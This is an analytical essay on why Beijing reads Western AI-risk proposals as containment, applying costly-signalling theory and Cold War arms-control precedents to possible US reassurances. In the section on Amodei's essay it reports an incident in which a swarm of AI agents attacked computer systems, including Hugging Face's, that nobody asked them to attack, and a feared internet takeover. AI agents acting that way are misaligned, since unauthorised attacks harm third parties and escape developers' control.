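# Costly signals that Western AI risk proposals are not meant to contain China

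## Why does Beijing hear containment in Western proposals on AI risk?

In September 2026 the head of a leading US AI company published an essay calling for slower AI development and continued limits on the sale of advanced chips to China. China's Foreign Ministry objected, and a Chinese state newspaper described the essay as a plan to contain China. The exchange was part of a longer dispute. Western governments, companies and researchers, above all in the United States, have proposed limits on AI systems they consider dangerous, and many Chinese officials and analysts suspect that these limits are a way to hold China back. China and the United States are the world's two leading AI powers, and they are unlikely to both accept a limit that one of them regards as a trap.

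### Amodei's essay

The company was Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and is a frontier developer, meaning a company that trains the most capable AI models. OpenAI and Google DeepMind are others, and Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI are close behind. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers should improve their models more slowly so that work on safety has time to catch up.

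Two of the dangers Amodei named recur in most Western proposals. One is misuse, in which a person uses a model to do harm, such as mounting a cyberattack or preparing a biological weapon. The other is loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its developers' intentions and they cannot reliably stop it. His main example of loss of control was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of the company Hugging Face. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet. He also worried that, because AI now helps build the next generation of AI, its capabilities could get ahead of anyone's understanding of them.

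Amodei's plan had three steps. First, each frontier developer would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Anthropic committed to this step on its own. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, to the extent that they could verify compliance. Amodei wrote that none of this meant they would stop training models.

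Amodei accepted that a global slowdown would need China's participation. But he also urged Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment for making them, and to act against smuggling and Chinese use of data centres abroad (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). He wanted a crackdown on unauthorised distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs to copy its abilities, and he wanted democracies to keep a lead "as large as possible", according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*. Chinese commentators seized in particular on his prediction that these measures would "slow China's progress enough to widen America's lead significantly" over the next three to five years, a passage that People's Daily Online's *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026)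 quoted at length.

The chip measures are export controls, which require a government licence to send listed goods, software or technology abroad. They matter in AI because training a frontier model takes enormous computing power, and a developer with fewer good chips must train smaller models or train more slowly. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee that US controls and a shortage of capital both constrain Chinese developers. Alibaba planned to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent roughly $80 billion in 2025 alone. Anthropic has long focused its advice to Washington on chips. In Senate testimony for the company, Chhabra (2025) called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most significant controllable factor in whether China closes the gap.

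### Beijing's replies

The official reply was the mildest. Asked about the essay, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said on 14 September that all parties should work together on AI and that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global governance. *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China’s AI development*, an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, quoted him.

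It is less clear what the Commerce Ministry was replying to. According to Stan, the ministry called Amodei's essay further proof that the US seeks "technological hegemony in AI". The Associated Press instead connects the ministry's remarks to a warning from the FBI and two other US agencies the week before, which accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" distillation of American models. The ministry called that accusation groundless, said that many AI companies use distillation, and accused the US of seeking to monopolize the industry. It is therefore safer to treat the ministry's remarks as a comment on US policy in general than as a considered answer to Amodei.

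The *Global Times* belongs to the *People's Daily*, the organ of the Chinese Communist Party, so its editorials carry some official weight but are not government statements. Its editorial of 13 September described Amodei's essay as "packed with containment provisions targeting China" and as a "Cold War playbook" for AI. ABC Color's *Medio oficial chino acusa a EE. UU* (2026), a report in a Paraguayan newspaper, gives the reasoning in more detail. According to the editorial, Amodei wants to strangle Chinese development and widen the gap before negotiating a slowdown with Beijing. The editorial listed three ways he would do this: the ban on chips and chipmaking machinery, action against distillation, and tighter security at US companies to prevent the theft of model weights (the parameters that hold what a model has learned).

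The newspaper also used the safety argument against excluding China, warning that exclusion would raise the "risks of loss of control in global AI development", in the English text quoted by NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call As "Cold War Playbook"*.

"Containment" here means holding back another state's power. The United States used the word for its policy toward the Soviet Union, hence the reference to a Cold War playbook. Chinese officials often make the same complaint in other terms, and about much more than chips. In *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on July 16, 2026*, China's Foreign Ministry said it opposed "technological blockade" and dividing countries by ideology. When a US regulator banned imports of humanoid robots later that month, the ministry accused Washington of "overstretching the concept of national security", in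 *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on July 29, 2026*. These complaints share the claim that Washington uses security or democratic values as a pretext for measures meant to stop Chinese companies from competing. An official who already sees a robot ban this way has little reason to see a proposal about AI risk differently.

### The suspicion as an argument

The argument behind the suspicion is roughly that the United States is ahead in AI and would stay ahead if everyone slowed down together. The people who ask China to join a slowdown also want to deny it the chips it would need to catch up, and they describe AI as a race that America must win. On this view, a slowdown on these terms is a means of keeping China behind, and the talk of safety is a cover.

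Most of the premises are factual claims, and most of them are correct. Chan estimated that Chinese models lag US frontier models by several months or more. The size of the gap is open to dispute, since Chinese models are just as capable by some measures, but President Trump said in September that the US was leading.

Whether a slowdown protects that lead depends on whom it applies to. Suppose, with invented figures, that US developers are six months ahead and then work at half speed for a year. If Chinese developers also work at half speed, the lead stays at six months. If they continue at full speed, the lead disappears. If export controls cut them to a quarter of their former speed, the lead grows to nine months despite the US slowdown.

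All three cases have a counterpart in the September debate. Amodei's second step, a slowdown confined to democratic countries, would by itself favour China, and *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) notes that he acknowledges the US lead limits how far such pacing can go. The British commentator Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, read the whole plan as a concession to Beijing. The export controls reverse the advantage that the slowdown alone would give China. Amodei promised that a coordinated strategy would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI", and from Beijing it looks as if China would make the sacrifice instead.

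It is also true that the US limits China's access to chips while asking for its cooperation. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, called this a contradiction in the *Global Times*. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute described Beijing's difficulty more neutrally to the Associated Press: if the US wants help with frontier safety while restricting China's access to computing power, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?"

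American speakers themselves give Beijing evidence that the US sees AI as a race. "Whoever wins AI, wins," Trump said the day after the essay appeared, and US policy declares AI dominance as its goal. Jack Clark (2025), a co-founder of Anthropic, told a House committee that America must both prevail over authoritarian AI and deal with the technology's risks. In a paper on what the competition might look like in 2028, Anthropic urged democracies not to make it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up. Gina Raimondo (2026), a former US commerce secretary, also paired competition with work on risk, in *Why the U.S. Must Simultaneously Compete—and Cooperate—With China on AI*. Some of those who talk of a race also have interests at stake. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces how US technology companies have used the theme since 2018 to argue for export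 controls and military contracts, and against regulation of themselves.

Amodei wrote that he wants China to progress more slowly. But the conclusion that his concern about safety is a pretext, and that he speaks for Washington, is an inference about his motives.

Amodei's support for export controls is consistent with a real concern about AI risk. When ChinaTalk asked how he reconciled the controls with his long-standing worry about racing, he replied that the two "aren't really opposed" and that he worried about the US and China being equally matched. On this view, a comfortable lead lets the leader slow down, while a close contest forces both sides to cut corners. Well before he called for a slowdown, he had called for strong export controls in a *Wall Street Journal* article in which he wrote of a "historic advantage" for the US and the free world (Amodei, 2025). He may have held both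 beliefs for years, or he may have wanted the advantage first and found the safety argument useful later. The texts alone fit both explanations equally well. Some Chinese critics prefer a commercial explanation. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University told the *Global Times* that Anthropic faces growing competition from Chinese open-source models and wants to protect its position.

The inference from Amodei's views to US government policy is weaker still. Stan remarked that the Commerce Ministry had treated a personal blog post as though it were White House policy. Trump rejected the call to slow down. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk endorsed the essay in general terms without taking up its demands on China, according to TVN24's *Chiny wbrew trendowi. "Sianie strachu"*, a Polish report. But separating Amodei from the government does not help Washington much,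 because the government declined the part of the plan that would have burdened American companies, while the part that burdens China, the controls on the most advanced chips, was already in force. A Chinese official could find that combination suspicious without misreading Amodei.

### Is the charge a bargaining position?

Chinese officials may also have reasons to allege containment even if they don't believe it. The editorial appeared eleven days before a planned meeting between Trump and Xi Jinping at which AI was a likely subject. A truce under which Beijing kept supplying rare earths to US industry in return for lower tariffs was also due for renewal. A government about to bargain over trade restrictions gains something by calling them illegitimate. ABC Color observed that Beijing answers criticism of its military spending with much the same charge. Alleging containment also supports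 China's own plans for AI governance. In July, 29 countries signed the founding agreement of a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization that China had championed, according to *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on July 20, 2026*. The organisation promises to represent the Global South, and that promise is more persuasive if Washington appears to be shutting others out.

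Trump has been open to selling China some capable chips, such as Nvidia's H200, but Beijing has avoided them to develop its own industry. If Beijing objected only to losing access to American chips, one would expect it to buy those on offer. But a government that expects containment would be wise not to depend on a supplier that could cut it off next year.

Beijing benefits from accusing the West of containment, but its officials may also believe the accusation. How much of it is real fear and how much is a negotiating tool matters to any Western government that hopes to change Chinese minds. Evidence of better intentions might reduce real fear, but Beijing could accept a concession and still repeat an accusation it finds useful in negotiations. Public statements do not reveal how much of the accusation is sincere.

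### Agreement that the risk exists

Chinese authorities appear to see AI risk as a real problem rather than a Western invention, so gestures from Washington could make a difference. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, points out that Xi devoted one of the four pillars of a speech in July to AI safety and urged countries to "ensure that AI is always under human control". The heads of the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Z.ai have publicly discussed safety evaluation. On the same weekend as the *Global Times* editorial, Minister of State Security Chen Yixin published an article calling for faster work on a system to prevent and manage AI security risks. His examples of new cyber threats included two American models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber.

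Chen's article also shows how shared vocabulary can mislead. He was worried about hostile forces using AI to undermine China's political and ideological security, which is not part of what Amodei means by safety. China Media Project, a group that studies Chinese media and political language, points to a similar difference in a Chinese technical standard for generative AI, which lists 31 main safety and security risks and puts violations of "core socialist values" at the top. Ten of the seventeen companies that had signed a much-praised Chinese pledge on AI safety helped draft the standard, so Western researchers who saw a consensus on catastrophic risk in the pledge were reading it generously. Still, the two sides do share concerns about cyberattacks, terrorist misuse and systems that escape human control. On these, they disagree less about whether the danger exists than about why the other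 side brings it up.

Xiao finds contradictions in both capitals. Washington says it wants to discuss shared risks while it expands sanctions and export controls, and Beijing asks for substantive talks but has not published a clear agenda for the dialogue that the two governments agreed in May to restart. The September replies did not change Amodei's offer. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) again combined coordination with China on safety with "holding the line on export controls". In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project wanted the US to go much further and pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to "signal seriousness to China".

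A US government that fears AI accidents and misuse, and would bear real costs to prevent them, could publish warnings about AI, invite Beijing to talks and restrict chip sales. So could a US government that wants to keep China behind and finds the language of safety convenient. A Chinese official who sees only these acts cannot tell which government is in office. Lifland's proposal rests on the idea that a sincere government must therefore do something that a containing one would not.

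## What makes a reassuring signal believable?

A government's intentions are private, but the theory of costly signalling, which political scientists borrowed from economics, explains how an observer can still learn something about them. The US government could again be either of two types: a sincere one, which fears AI accidents and misuse and does not want to hold China back, or a containing one, which does want to hold China back.

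A government seeking an agreement that protects both countries and a government trying to slow China down both want Beijing to think they are sincere. Because Beijing knows that the second has good reason to pretend, it learns very little from a plain statement of good intentions. Game theorists call such a statement cheap talk, since an insincere speaker can make it as easily as a sincere one. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), a paper on how the US could persuade rivals that it would not abuse a lead in AI, treats private diplomatic assurances as the standard example. It adds that officials who emphasise the same goals consistently over a long period do provide some evidence about their aims.

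Real governments don't fit neatly into these two types. An administration could fear AI accidents and also want to hold China back, as Amodei does. Some acts would then prove that the fear is real without reducing the suspicion of containment. More money for safety research is one example, because a government with both aims would gladly spend it. To reduce the suspicion, Washington has to do something that would hurt a government that wants China to stay behind.

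### The price has to differ

The economist Michael Spence described a signal as an activity whose cost "varies with product quality" (quoted in Quek 2020, *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*). His best-known example was education. A degree can impress employers even if it teaches nothing useful, as long as able people find it easier to get one.

The same condition applies to governments. Suppose Beijing's trust is worth 10 points to a US government, whether that government is sincere or wants to contain China. A certain act would take 6 points from the sincere government and 15 from the containing one. The sincere government would come out 4 points ahead, so it acts. The containing government would lose 5 points overall, so it doesn't, and Beijing can tell them apart. If the act took 6 points from either government, both would do it and Beijing would learn nothing. If it took 15 from either,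 neither would do it.

In general, an act distinguishes a sincere government from a containing one if it costs the containing government more than that government gains from Beijing's trust, and costs the sincere government less than it gains. The act is therefore convincing because of this differential cost, not merely because the sacrifice is large. Yoder (2026) makes the same point in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, writing that a credible signal need not cost an honest sender anything, so long as it would cost a dishonest one.

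### How far should Beijing change its mind?

Few acts separate the two governments perfectly. Usually a sincere government is only more likely than a containing one to do a given thing, and Bayes' rule gives the size of the change in belief that follows:

Chance of sincerity after the act = (prior chance × probability that a sincere government acts) ÷ (overall probability of the act)

Suppose, using illustrative figures, that Beijing thinks there is a 30% chance that Washington is sincere. Washington then issues a statement about shared risks, which a sincere government would issue with probability 0.6 and one trying to contain China would issue with probability 0.5. The probability that Washington is sincere and issues the statement is 0.30 × 0.6 = 0.18, and the probability that it is trying to contain China and issues the statement is 0.70 × 0.5 = 0.35. The statement therefore raises Beijing's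 estimate that Washington is sincere only from 30% to 0.18 ÷ 0.53, or about 34%.

Now suppose that Washington takes a costly step, which a sincere government would take with probability 0.4 and a containing one with probability 0.05. The probability that Washington is sincere and takes the step is 0.12, and the probability that it seeks containment and takes the step is 0.035, so the new estimate that it is sincere is 0.12 ÷ 0.155, or 77%. A sincere government is less likely to take the step than to issue the statement, because it too has to give something up. The step is still far better evidence, because a sincere government is eight times as likely as a containing one to take it, but only 1.2 times as likely to issue the statement.

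If Washington does not take the costly step, Beijing's estimate of the chance that Washington is sincere falls from 30% to 21%. Inaction is only weak evidence of bad intentions, since most sincere governments in this example would not have taken the step either.

The result depends heavily on Beijing's assumptions. If Chinese officials think a government trying to contain China would do the same thing with probability 0.2, perhaps because they see some hidden advantage in it, the estimate rises only to 46%. If they accept the original probabilities but start from an estimate of 10% rather than 30%, it rises to 47%. A measure that American officials are certain is a sacrifice may still have little effect if Beijing thinks a government trying to contain China could well have taken it too.

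### Four ways to pay

Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two ways leaders can make a signal costly. They can tie their hands by making a promise or threat that they would be punished heavily for breaking, usually by an audience such as voters. Or they can sink costs by spending money at the start that they can't recover, as in Fearon's example of mobilising troops.

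Quek noticed that these two methods differ in two respects. A sunk cost falls in the present whatever the sender does next, while the cost of tied hands falls in the future and depends on what the sender does. Quek called the two remaining combinations installment costs and reducible costs. His example of an installment cost is the upkeep of a nuclear base in an allied country. Building the base is a sunk cost, but the guards, maintenance and risk of accidents continue for years. His example of a reducible cost is a programme of bomb shelters, which is expensive in peacetime but saves lives in a war, so a state that means to fight recovers part of the expense.

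Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) applied the four mechanisms to AI in a 2023 brief, *Decoding Intentions*.

| Mechanism | When the sender pays | Does the price depend on later conduct? | An example in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes, the sender pays only if it breaks its word | A public commitment to test and evaluate AI models |
| Sunk cost | At the start | No | Licensing and registration requirements for AI algorithms |
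| Installment cost | Later, often over years | No | Accounting tools for the use of AI chips in data centres |
| Reducible cost | At the start | Yes, the sender can earn some of it back | Investment in more interpretable AI models, whose workings people can inspect |

These examples show how a government or company might pay for a signal, but not all of them bear on containment. A government that invests in interpretable models recovers the money if the models turn out to be more reliable, whether or not it wants to hold China back. For reassurance, it should recover the money only if it keeps its promise. Patell and Guest adapt the idea this way, for instance by having a third party hold American assets and return them only if Washington complies. Licensing raises a different difficulty because developers would bear much of the expense, while the government would mainly face political trouble,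 so a foreign observer might not count licensing as a sacrifice by Washington.

Most real signals combine several kinds of cost. A licensing law would take political effort to get through Congress, require staff and money every year afterwards, and embarrass whoever repealed it. Quek also warns that some installment costs are less certain than they look. If the sender can stop bearing them, the receiver will doubt that they will continue, and the sender may need to tie its hands to make them believable. An inspection office that depends on an annual budget would have this weakness.

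Quek tested the mechanisms in survey experiments with 1,707 American adults in December 2017. Respondents read that Country X had threatened to go to war over a piece of territory, and that the signal had cost X (or would cost it) 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale. They then judged whether X would carry out its threat. Sunk, installment and tied-hands costs raised X's credibility only at 10, while reducible costs raised it even at 2. The respondents were judging threats between unnamed countries, so the experiments cannot show how Chinese officials would read an American assurance. But they suggest that an audience may ignore small costs altogether, so a government should not assume that several small gestures add up.

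### Why is it harder to reassure than to threaten?

Most scholars accept that governments can sometimes convince each other of a threat, but there is more disagreement about whether they can convince each other of peaceful aims. Yoder thinks they can, but that it is systematically harder, largely because of what a government must give up to be honest.

A president who truly intends to fight loses nothing by saying so in the strongest terms, because only a bluffer risks being punished for backing down. A government with peaceful aims can rarely show them convincingly without harming its own position. If it cuts its army, it becomes weaker against the rival it wants to reassure and against everyone else. If it opens its economy to a rival on generous terms, it becomes easier to coerce. The equivalent in AI would be a limit that slowed American developers relative to all their competitors, not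 only Chinese ones. Some sincere governments will decide that the sacrifice is too great, and when they don't make it, a hostile government can more easily get away with weak gestures too.

Tying hands is also less useful for assurances, because it works only if somebody punishes a broken promise. According to Yoder, voters often value a reputation for toughness and are unlikely to punish a leader who withdraws a concession to an adversary. He cites experiments in which people punished broken assurances less than empty threats, or not at all. However, Patell and Guest cite a 2025 survey experiment from which Takei concluded that audience costs can make assurances credible. Allies could punish a broken promise instead, but they would have to matter to Washington, have an alternative to relying on it, and dislike the return to confrontation, which an ally that shares Washington's worries about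 China might welcome.

In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, the political scientist Andrew Kydd (2000) concluded that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are willing to take more risk for the sake of cooperation than untrustworthy states are. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, explain why trustworthy states would often be more willing. Benign and hostile states lose equally when someone takes advantage of them, but a hostile state that cooperates also gives up the chance to take advantage of the other side.

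In their game, each of two states either cooperates or holds back. A state that cooperates alone loses 1, and if both hold back, both get 0. A benign state gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if it holds back while the other cooperates. For a hostile state, these two payoffs are swapped. Suppose each state believes there is a 30% chance that the other is benign, and only benign states cooperate. In a single round, a benign state then expects 0.3 × 2 − 0.7 × 1 = −0.1 if it cooperates and 0.3 if it holds back, so even two benign states fail to cooperate.

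A second round changes this, provided that the first has the right stakes. Let *a* be the size of the first round relative to the second:

- A hostile state that exploits at once expects 0.6*a*, and nothing later because it has given itself away. If it pretends to be benign, it expects −0.4*a* in the first round and 0.6 in the second, when it betrays the other side. Pretending stops paying once *a* is greater than 0.6.
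- A benign state that cooperates expects −0.1*a* at first and 0.6 later. If it holds back, it gets 0.3*a* and then nothing, because the other side now takes it for hostile. It will cooperate as long as *a* is less than 1.5.

A first step between those two values therefore separates benign states from hostile ones. With lower stakes, a hostile state risks little by pretending to be benign, while a benign state won't risk going first if the stakes are higher. When the initial chance of a benign partner is 10% instead of 30%, the range narrows to between 0.2 and 0.25. A suitable first step still exists, as Kydd's theory predicts, but the two sides would have to judge its size almost exactly.

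When Yoder and Haynes had people play the game in a laboratory, benign players identified one another best at moderate stakes, as the theory predicts. But they cooperated less often than predicted, and much doubt remained even after the best signals. Low initial trust also made cooperation harder, although in Kydd's model the right stakes would make up for it. Since Beijing's trust in Washington is low, the experiment gives some reason to expect that even a well-designed first step would achieve less than the theory predicts.

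Beijing might also misunderstand what an act was about. Yoder gives the example of the South China Sea, where American observers cannot easily tell whether China wants islands for their resources, for national identity or to control trade routes. Only the last would threaten something Washington considers vital. A government with hostile aims has reason to encourage the harmless reading, whereas a state making a threat wants its rival to know which issue it cares about most. Chinese officials face the same puzzle over American AI policy. A US law to protect children from chatbots would restrict American companies but reveal nothing about American intentions toward China. Looser limits on chip sales might reflect goodwill, or only Nvidia's desire for revenue.

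Beijing can make American signals more informative through its own behaviour. Yoder notes that a hostile sender gains less from pretending to be friendly if the receiver takes some precautions whatever the sender does. If China keeps developing its own chips regardless of American policy, an American government that wants to contain it cannot hope to keep it dependent by seeming friendly, and so has less reason to send a costly signal of good faith. China's self-reliance may therefore be more compatible with reassurance than it appears to Washington.

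### Promises about a different future

Signals are least reliable when the balance of power is changing. Yoder recounts that in the early 2000s, China was trying to reassure the United States. It cooperated with most American-led institutions, but it would have done the same while it was still weak if it meant to overturn them later, so American observers could not tell what it intended. In AI, the United States might become much stronger, and Beijing has to wonder what Washington would do then.

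Patell and Guest examine an extreme version of this worry. They imagine that AI might give the US a "decisive strategic advantage", the ability to get its way in every field indefinitely, and that rivals might consider war to prevent this. They think such an advantage may not be possible. The suspicion of containment involves smaller stakes, such as markets, military strength and a lead of some years. But the two problems they identify, "power shift" and "type shift", arise whenever a promise has to hold in a future very unlike the present.

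The power shift problem is that the gain from breaking a promise can outgrow the penalty. Suppose that by breaking a promise to China, Washington would lose 50 points in reputation and trade but gain an advantage worth only 20 points today, so it keeps its word. If AI doubles that advantage every year, it will be worth 80 points after two years, and a government that wants to contain China would then break the promise. Chinese officials who can foresee this will discount the promise from the start. The penalty may also shrink, because other countries find it harder to punish a state that no longer needs them.

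Patell and Guest go further and argue that, under these conditions, China cannot use sunk or installment costs to tell the two kinds of government apart at all. Suppose that a conflict with China would leave either government 10 points worse off, and that the containing government also expects to gain 20 points later by exploiting its advantage. The sincere government will give up as many as 10 points to win China's trust and avoid the conflict. The containing government will give up as many as 30, because China's trust would also bring it the later gain. Any sacrifice large enough to deter the containing government would therefore deter the sincere one too.

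This is a serious objection to the idea that Washington could win trust just by making expensive gestures. But Patell and Guest assume that a given gesture is an equal sacrifice for a government that wants to contain China and for a sincere one. Their result does not rule out gestures that are a greater sacrifice for the containing government, such as giving up part of a lead that it values and a sincere government could do without. Giving up part of that lead could therefore be better evidence of Washington's intentions than wasting money, which proves little.

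A promise can also reassure Beijing without revealing whether the government making it wants to contain China. If the penalty for breaking the promise is larger than anything a government seeking containment could gain by breaking it, both kinds of government will make the promise and keep it. Beijing would not need to know which kind it was dealing with. Patell and Guest find that tied hands and reducible costs can have this effect in principle, because how much the government loses depends on its later conduct. They doubt that a loss of reputation alone would be a large enough penalty in practice.

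They are more hopeful once they allow for uncertainty. China may doubt that AI will ever give the US such an advantage, that the US is on course to gain it, or that the US would use it to crush its rivals. A promise may also need to hold only until China catches up. If Chinese developers are months rather than decades behind, as Chan's estimate suggests, a commitment lasting a few years could be worth having.

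The type shift problem is that leaders and their aims change. A sincere president can lose an election or change his mind. Patell and Guest add that a rival may expect Washington to grow more aggressive as dominance comes within reach. In their formula, Beijing will accept a sincere promise only if the chance that Washington turns hostile is no greater than the loss from acting on distrust divided by the loss from trusting wrongly.

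If distrust would leave China 20 points worse off (through a faster and more dangerous race, for example) and misplaced trust would leave it 100 points worse off, trusting makes sense only if the chance that the trust is misplaced is below 20%. Suppose American policy has a 12% chance of turning hostile each year. Over two years the chance is about 23%, so China could reasonably accept a one-year arrangement and refuse the same arrangement for two years.

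The problem also weakens the costly act in the earlier example, which raised Beijing's estimate of the chance that Washington is sincere to 77%. If there is a 20% chance that a sincere government will be replaced by one that seeks to contain China before the promise matters, and no chance of the reverse, the chance that Beijing will then be dealing with a sincere government is only 62%.

### Four tests for an American signal

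A measure meant to reassure Beijing should first of all have a high differential cost. If a government that wanted to keep China behind would have taken the measure anyway, for example because it wins votes, helps American companies or requires giving up nothing that such a government values, Chinese officials have no reason to change their minds. This has to be judged as Beijing would judge it, given its suspicions.

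The second test is visibility. Chinese officials must be able to see that Washington has acted, that it has not quietly stopped and that the act concerns China's position in AI rather than a domestic dispute. An act such as passing a law is easy to observe, but showing that something does not exist is much harder. To prove that no American company was training a secret model, Washington might have to let others track large amounts of computing power across the country, according to Patell and Guest. Letting Beijing check a signal thoroughly may reveal more than Washington can accept. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* likewise warns of a tension between transparency, privacy and security.

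The third criterion is durability, which matters because of power shift and type shift. A measure should survive a change of president and remain costly to abandon if AI becomes far more valuable. A policy that one official can reverse with a signature does badly on this criterion, even if the official who adopted it was sincere. It may still be useful for a short-term arrangement.

The last test is the risk to the United States if China does not reciprocate. Kydd's work implies that this risk should not be zero, since a government trying to contain China could also take a step that exposed it to no loss. But if the risk is too great, a sincere government will refuse to go first, or its opponents at home will stop it. Limiting the risk can make the signal less durable. For example, a limit that lapses unless China responds within a year protects the United States against a one-sided sacrifice,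 but it also makes the limit easy to abandon for a government that wants containment.

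## Have unilateral concessions reassured a rival before?

Governments have sometimes given up weapons or tests without waiting for a rival to do the same. Many of the American and Soviet records are now open, so historians can check what the rival privately thought of these concessions. In some cases the rival responded within days, and in others it took years. In one case, a concession led to a treaty that the rival signed, apparently without believing the concession was real.

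### Osgood's small steps and Kennedy's test

Charles Osgood, a psychologist at the University of Illinois, proposed that a country might end an arms race through a series of conciliatory gestures. He observed that the superpowers already copied each other. *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit*, a 1961 news report, quotes him as saying that each hostile move produced "a corresponding military reaction and a psychological mirror image". He wanted to run this process in reverse and called the method graduated reciprocation in tension reduction, or GRIT. One side announces a small conciliatory step, takes it on schedule, and invites an answer without demanding one. It continues for a while even if no answer comes. If the rival reciprocates, the next step is larger. Throughout, the side that goes first keeps enough weapons to deter an attack.

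A hostile government could also take a step small enough to be safe. Osgood relied on repetition to overcome this problem. On the figures used earlier to compare a statement with a costly step, eleven or twelve gestures as weak as the statement would be about as convincing as the one costly step, but only if each gesture were independent evidence. Usually they aren't independent, because a government that made the first gesture for show has the same reason to make the second. Repetition is stronger evidence when the steps involve larger and larger sacrifices, or when the sender keeps making concessions and gets nothing in return.

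On 10 June 1963 President John F. Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. The US gave up little, since it had completed a large series of atmospheric tests the year before and could still test underground. Within two months the US, the Soviet Union and Britain had signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The US and the Soviet Union then made other gestures, which they discussed informally but did not negotiate in detail or verify, according to Russia Matters. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev spoke of "a policy of reciprocal example".

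Russia Matters writes that Kennedy drew on Osgood's ideas, while the Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives Reduce Tensions 50 Years Ago and Today* says only that he was familiar with Osgood's book. Either way, the episode shows that small steps can draw a response when trust is low. Less than two years earlier, Moscow had ended a joint test moratorium that had lasted since 1958. CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023) attributes the moratorium's collapse partly to doubts about verification and to competition for public opinion.

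But Kennedy's gesture may not have caused the thaw. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had frightened both governments, they had discussed a test ban for years, and Kennedy announced in the same speech that high-level talks would soon begin in Moscow. Khrushchev may have wanted the treaty anyway. Neither government tried the larger steps that Osgood had in mind for later, and both kept testing nuclear weapons underground. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni found that the process had stalled by the autumn because allies, especially West Germany, objected and an election year was approaching.

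### A treaty without trust

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons and restricted American work to defence, such as immunisation. *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust* (Bidgood and Revill, 2026), a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, shows that he gave up less than it seemed. The US had a limited stock of these weapons and a far more reliable nuclear arsenal, and the National Security Council judged their retaliatory value "not great". Nixon kept chemical weapons, which his officials valued more.

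Nixon renounced biological weapons mainly for reasons other than reassuring Moscow. Critics at home and abroad were attacking the United States for using tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam, and officials feared that poorer countries would acquire cheap biological weapons. Secret American trials had shown that such weapons could kill huge numbers of people. Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare* therefore interprets the renunciation as a deliberate attempt to mislead other countries into thinking the weapons were not worth having.

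The US tried to prove that it had ended its biological weapons programme. From July 1971 it destroyed its stocks and converted its facilities. The press covered this widely, and the Soviet health minister accepted an invitation to visit one of the facilities. But Sergei Rogov, who directed a Russian institute for the study of the United States, later told Western scholars that the Soviet military "would not have believed the US assurances" whatever the US did. Some Russian scholars still maintain that the American programme continued. Rogov was speaking from memory and about the military, so his account does not establish what the political leaders thought.

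Soviet diplomats nevertheless dropped their demand to deal with chemical and biological weapons together. In August 1971 the Soviet and American governments presented identical drafts of what became the Biological Weapons Convention. Both were more interested in the nuclear talks, which they hoped the convention would help. The convention had no inspection system, and after signing it in 1972 the Soviet Union secretly expanded its biological weapons programme. China could likewise sign an AI agreement because it suited Beijing, without becoming less suspicious of Washington.

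### Gorbachev's two attempts

The Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev stopped all his country's nuclear tests on 6 August 1985. He renewed the moratorium several times and kept to it for 19 months, while the US carried out more than 20 tests. The Los Angeles Times (1986) reported that by December 1986 the Soviet government had counted 24 US tests and was complaining that it could not show restraint "indefinitely".

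The Reagan administration called the moratorium propaganda. Gorbachev had told Reagan about it in a private letter only a day before announcing it, and American officials who remembered how the earlier moratorium had ended were determined "never to be taken in again", in the words of the diplomat Jack Matlock. They also doubted that Moscow was giving anything up, because the Soviet nuclear modernisation programme was slowing down while the American one was at full strength and needed tests. Reagan told reporters that the Soviets had "finished their tests" and that a joint halt would keep the US from catching up.

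Some officials thought the moratorium's real target was the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's missile defence plan. Bidgood and Revill found some support for this in a Soviet paper, written before a 1986 summit, on how test limits could constrain American work on directed-energy weapons. A Soviet government that only wanted to hold back American weapons might well have declared the same moratorium.

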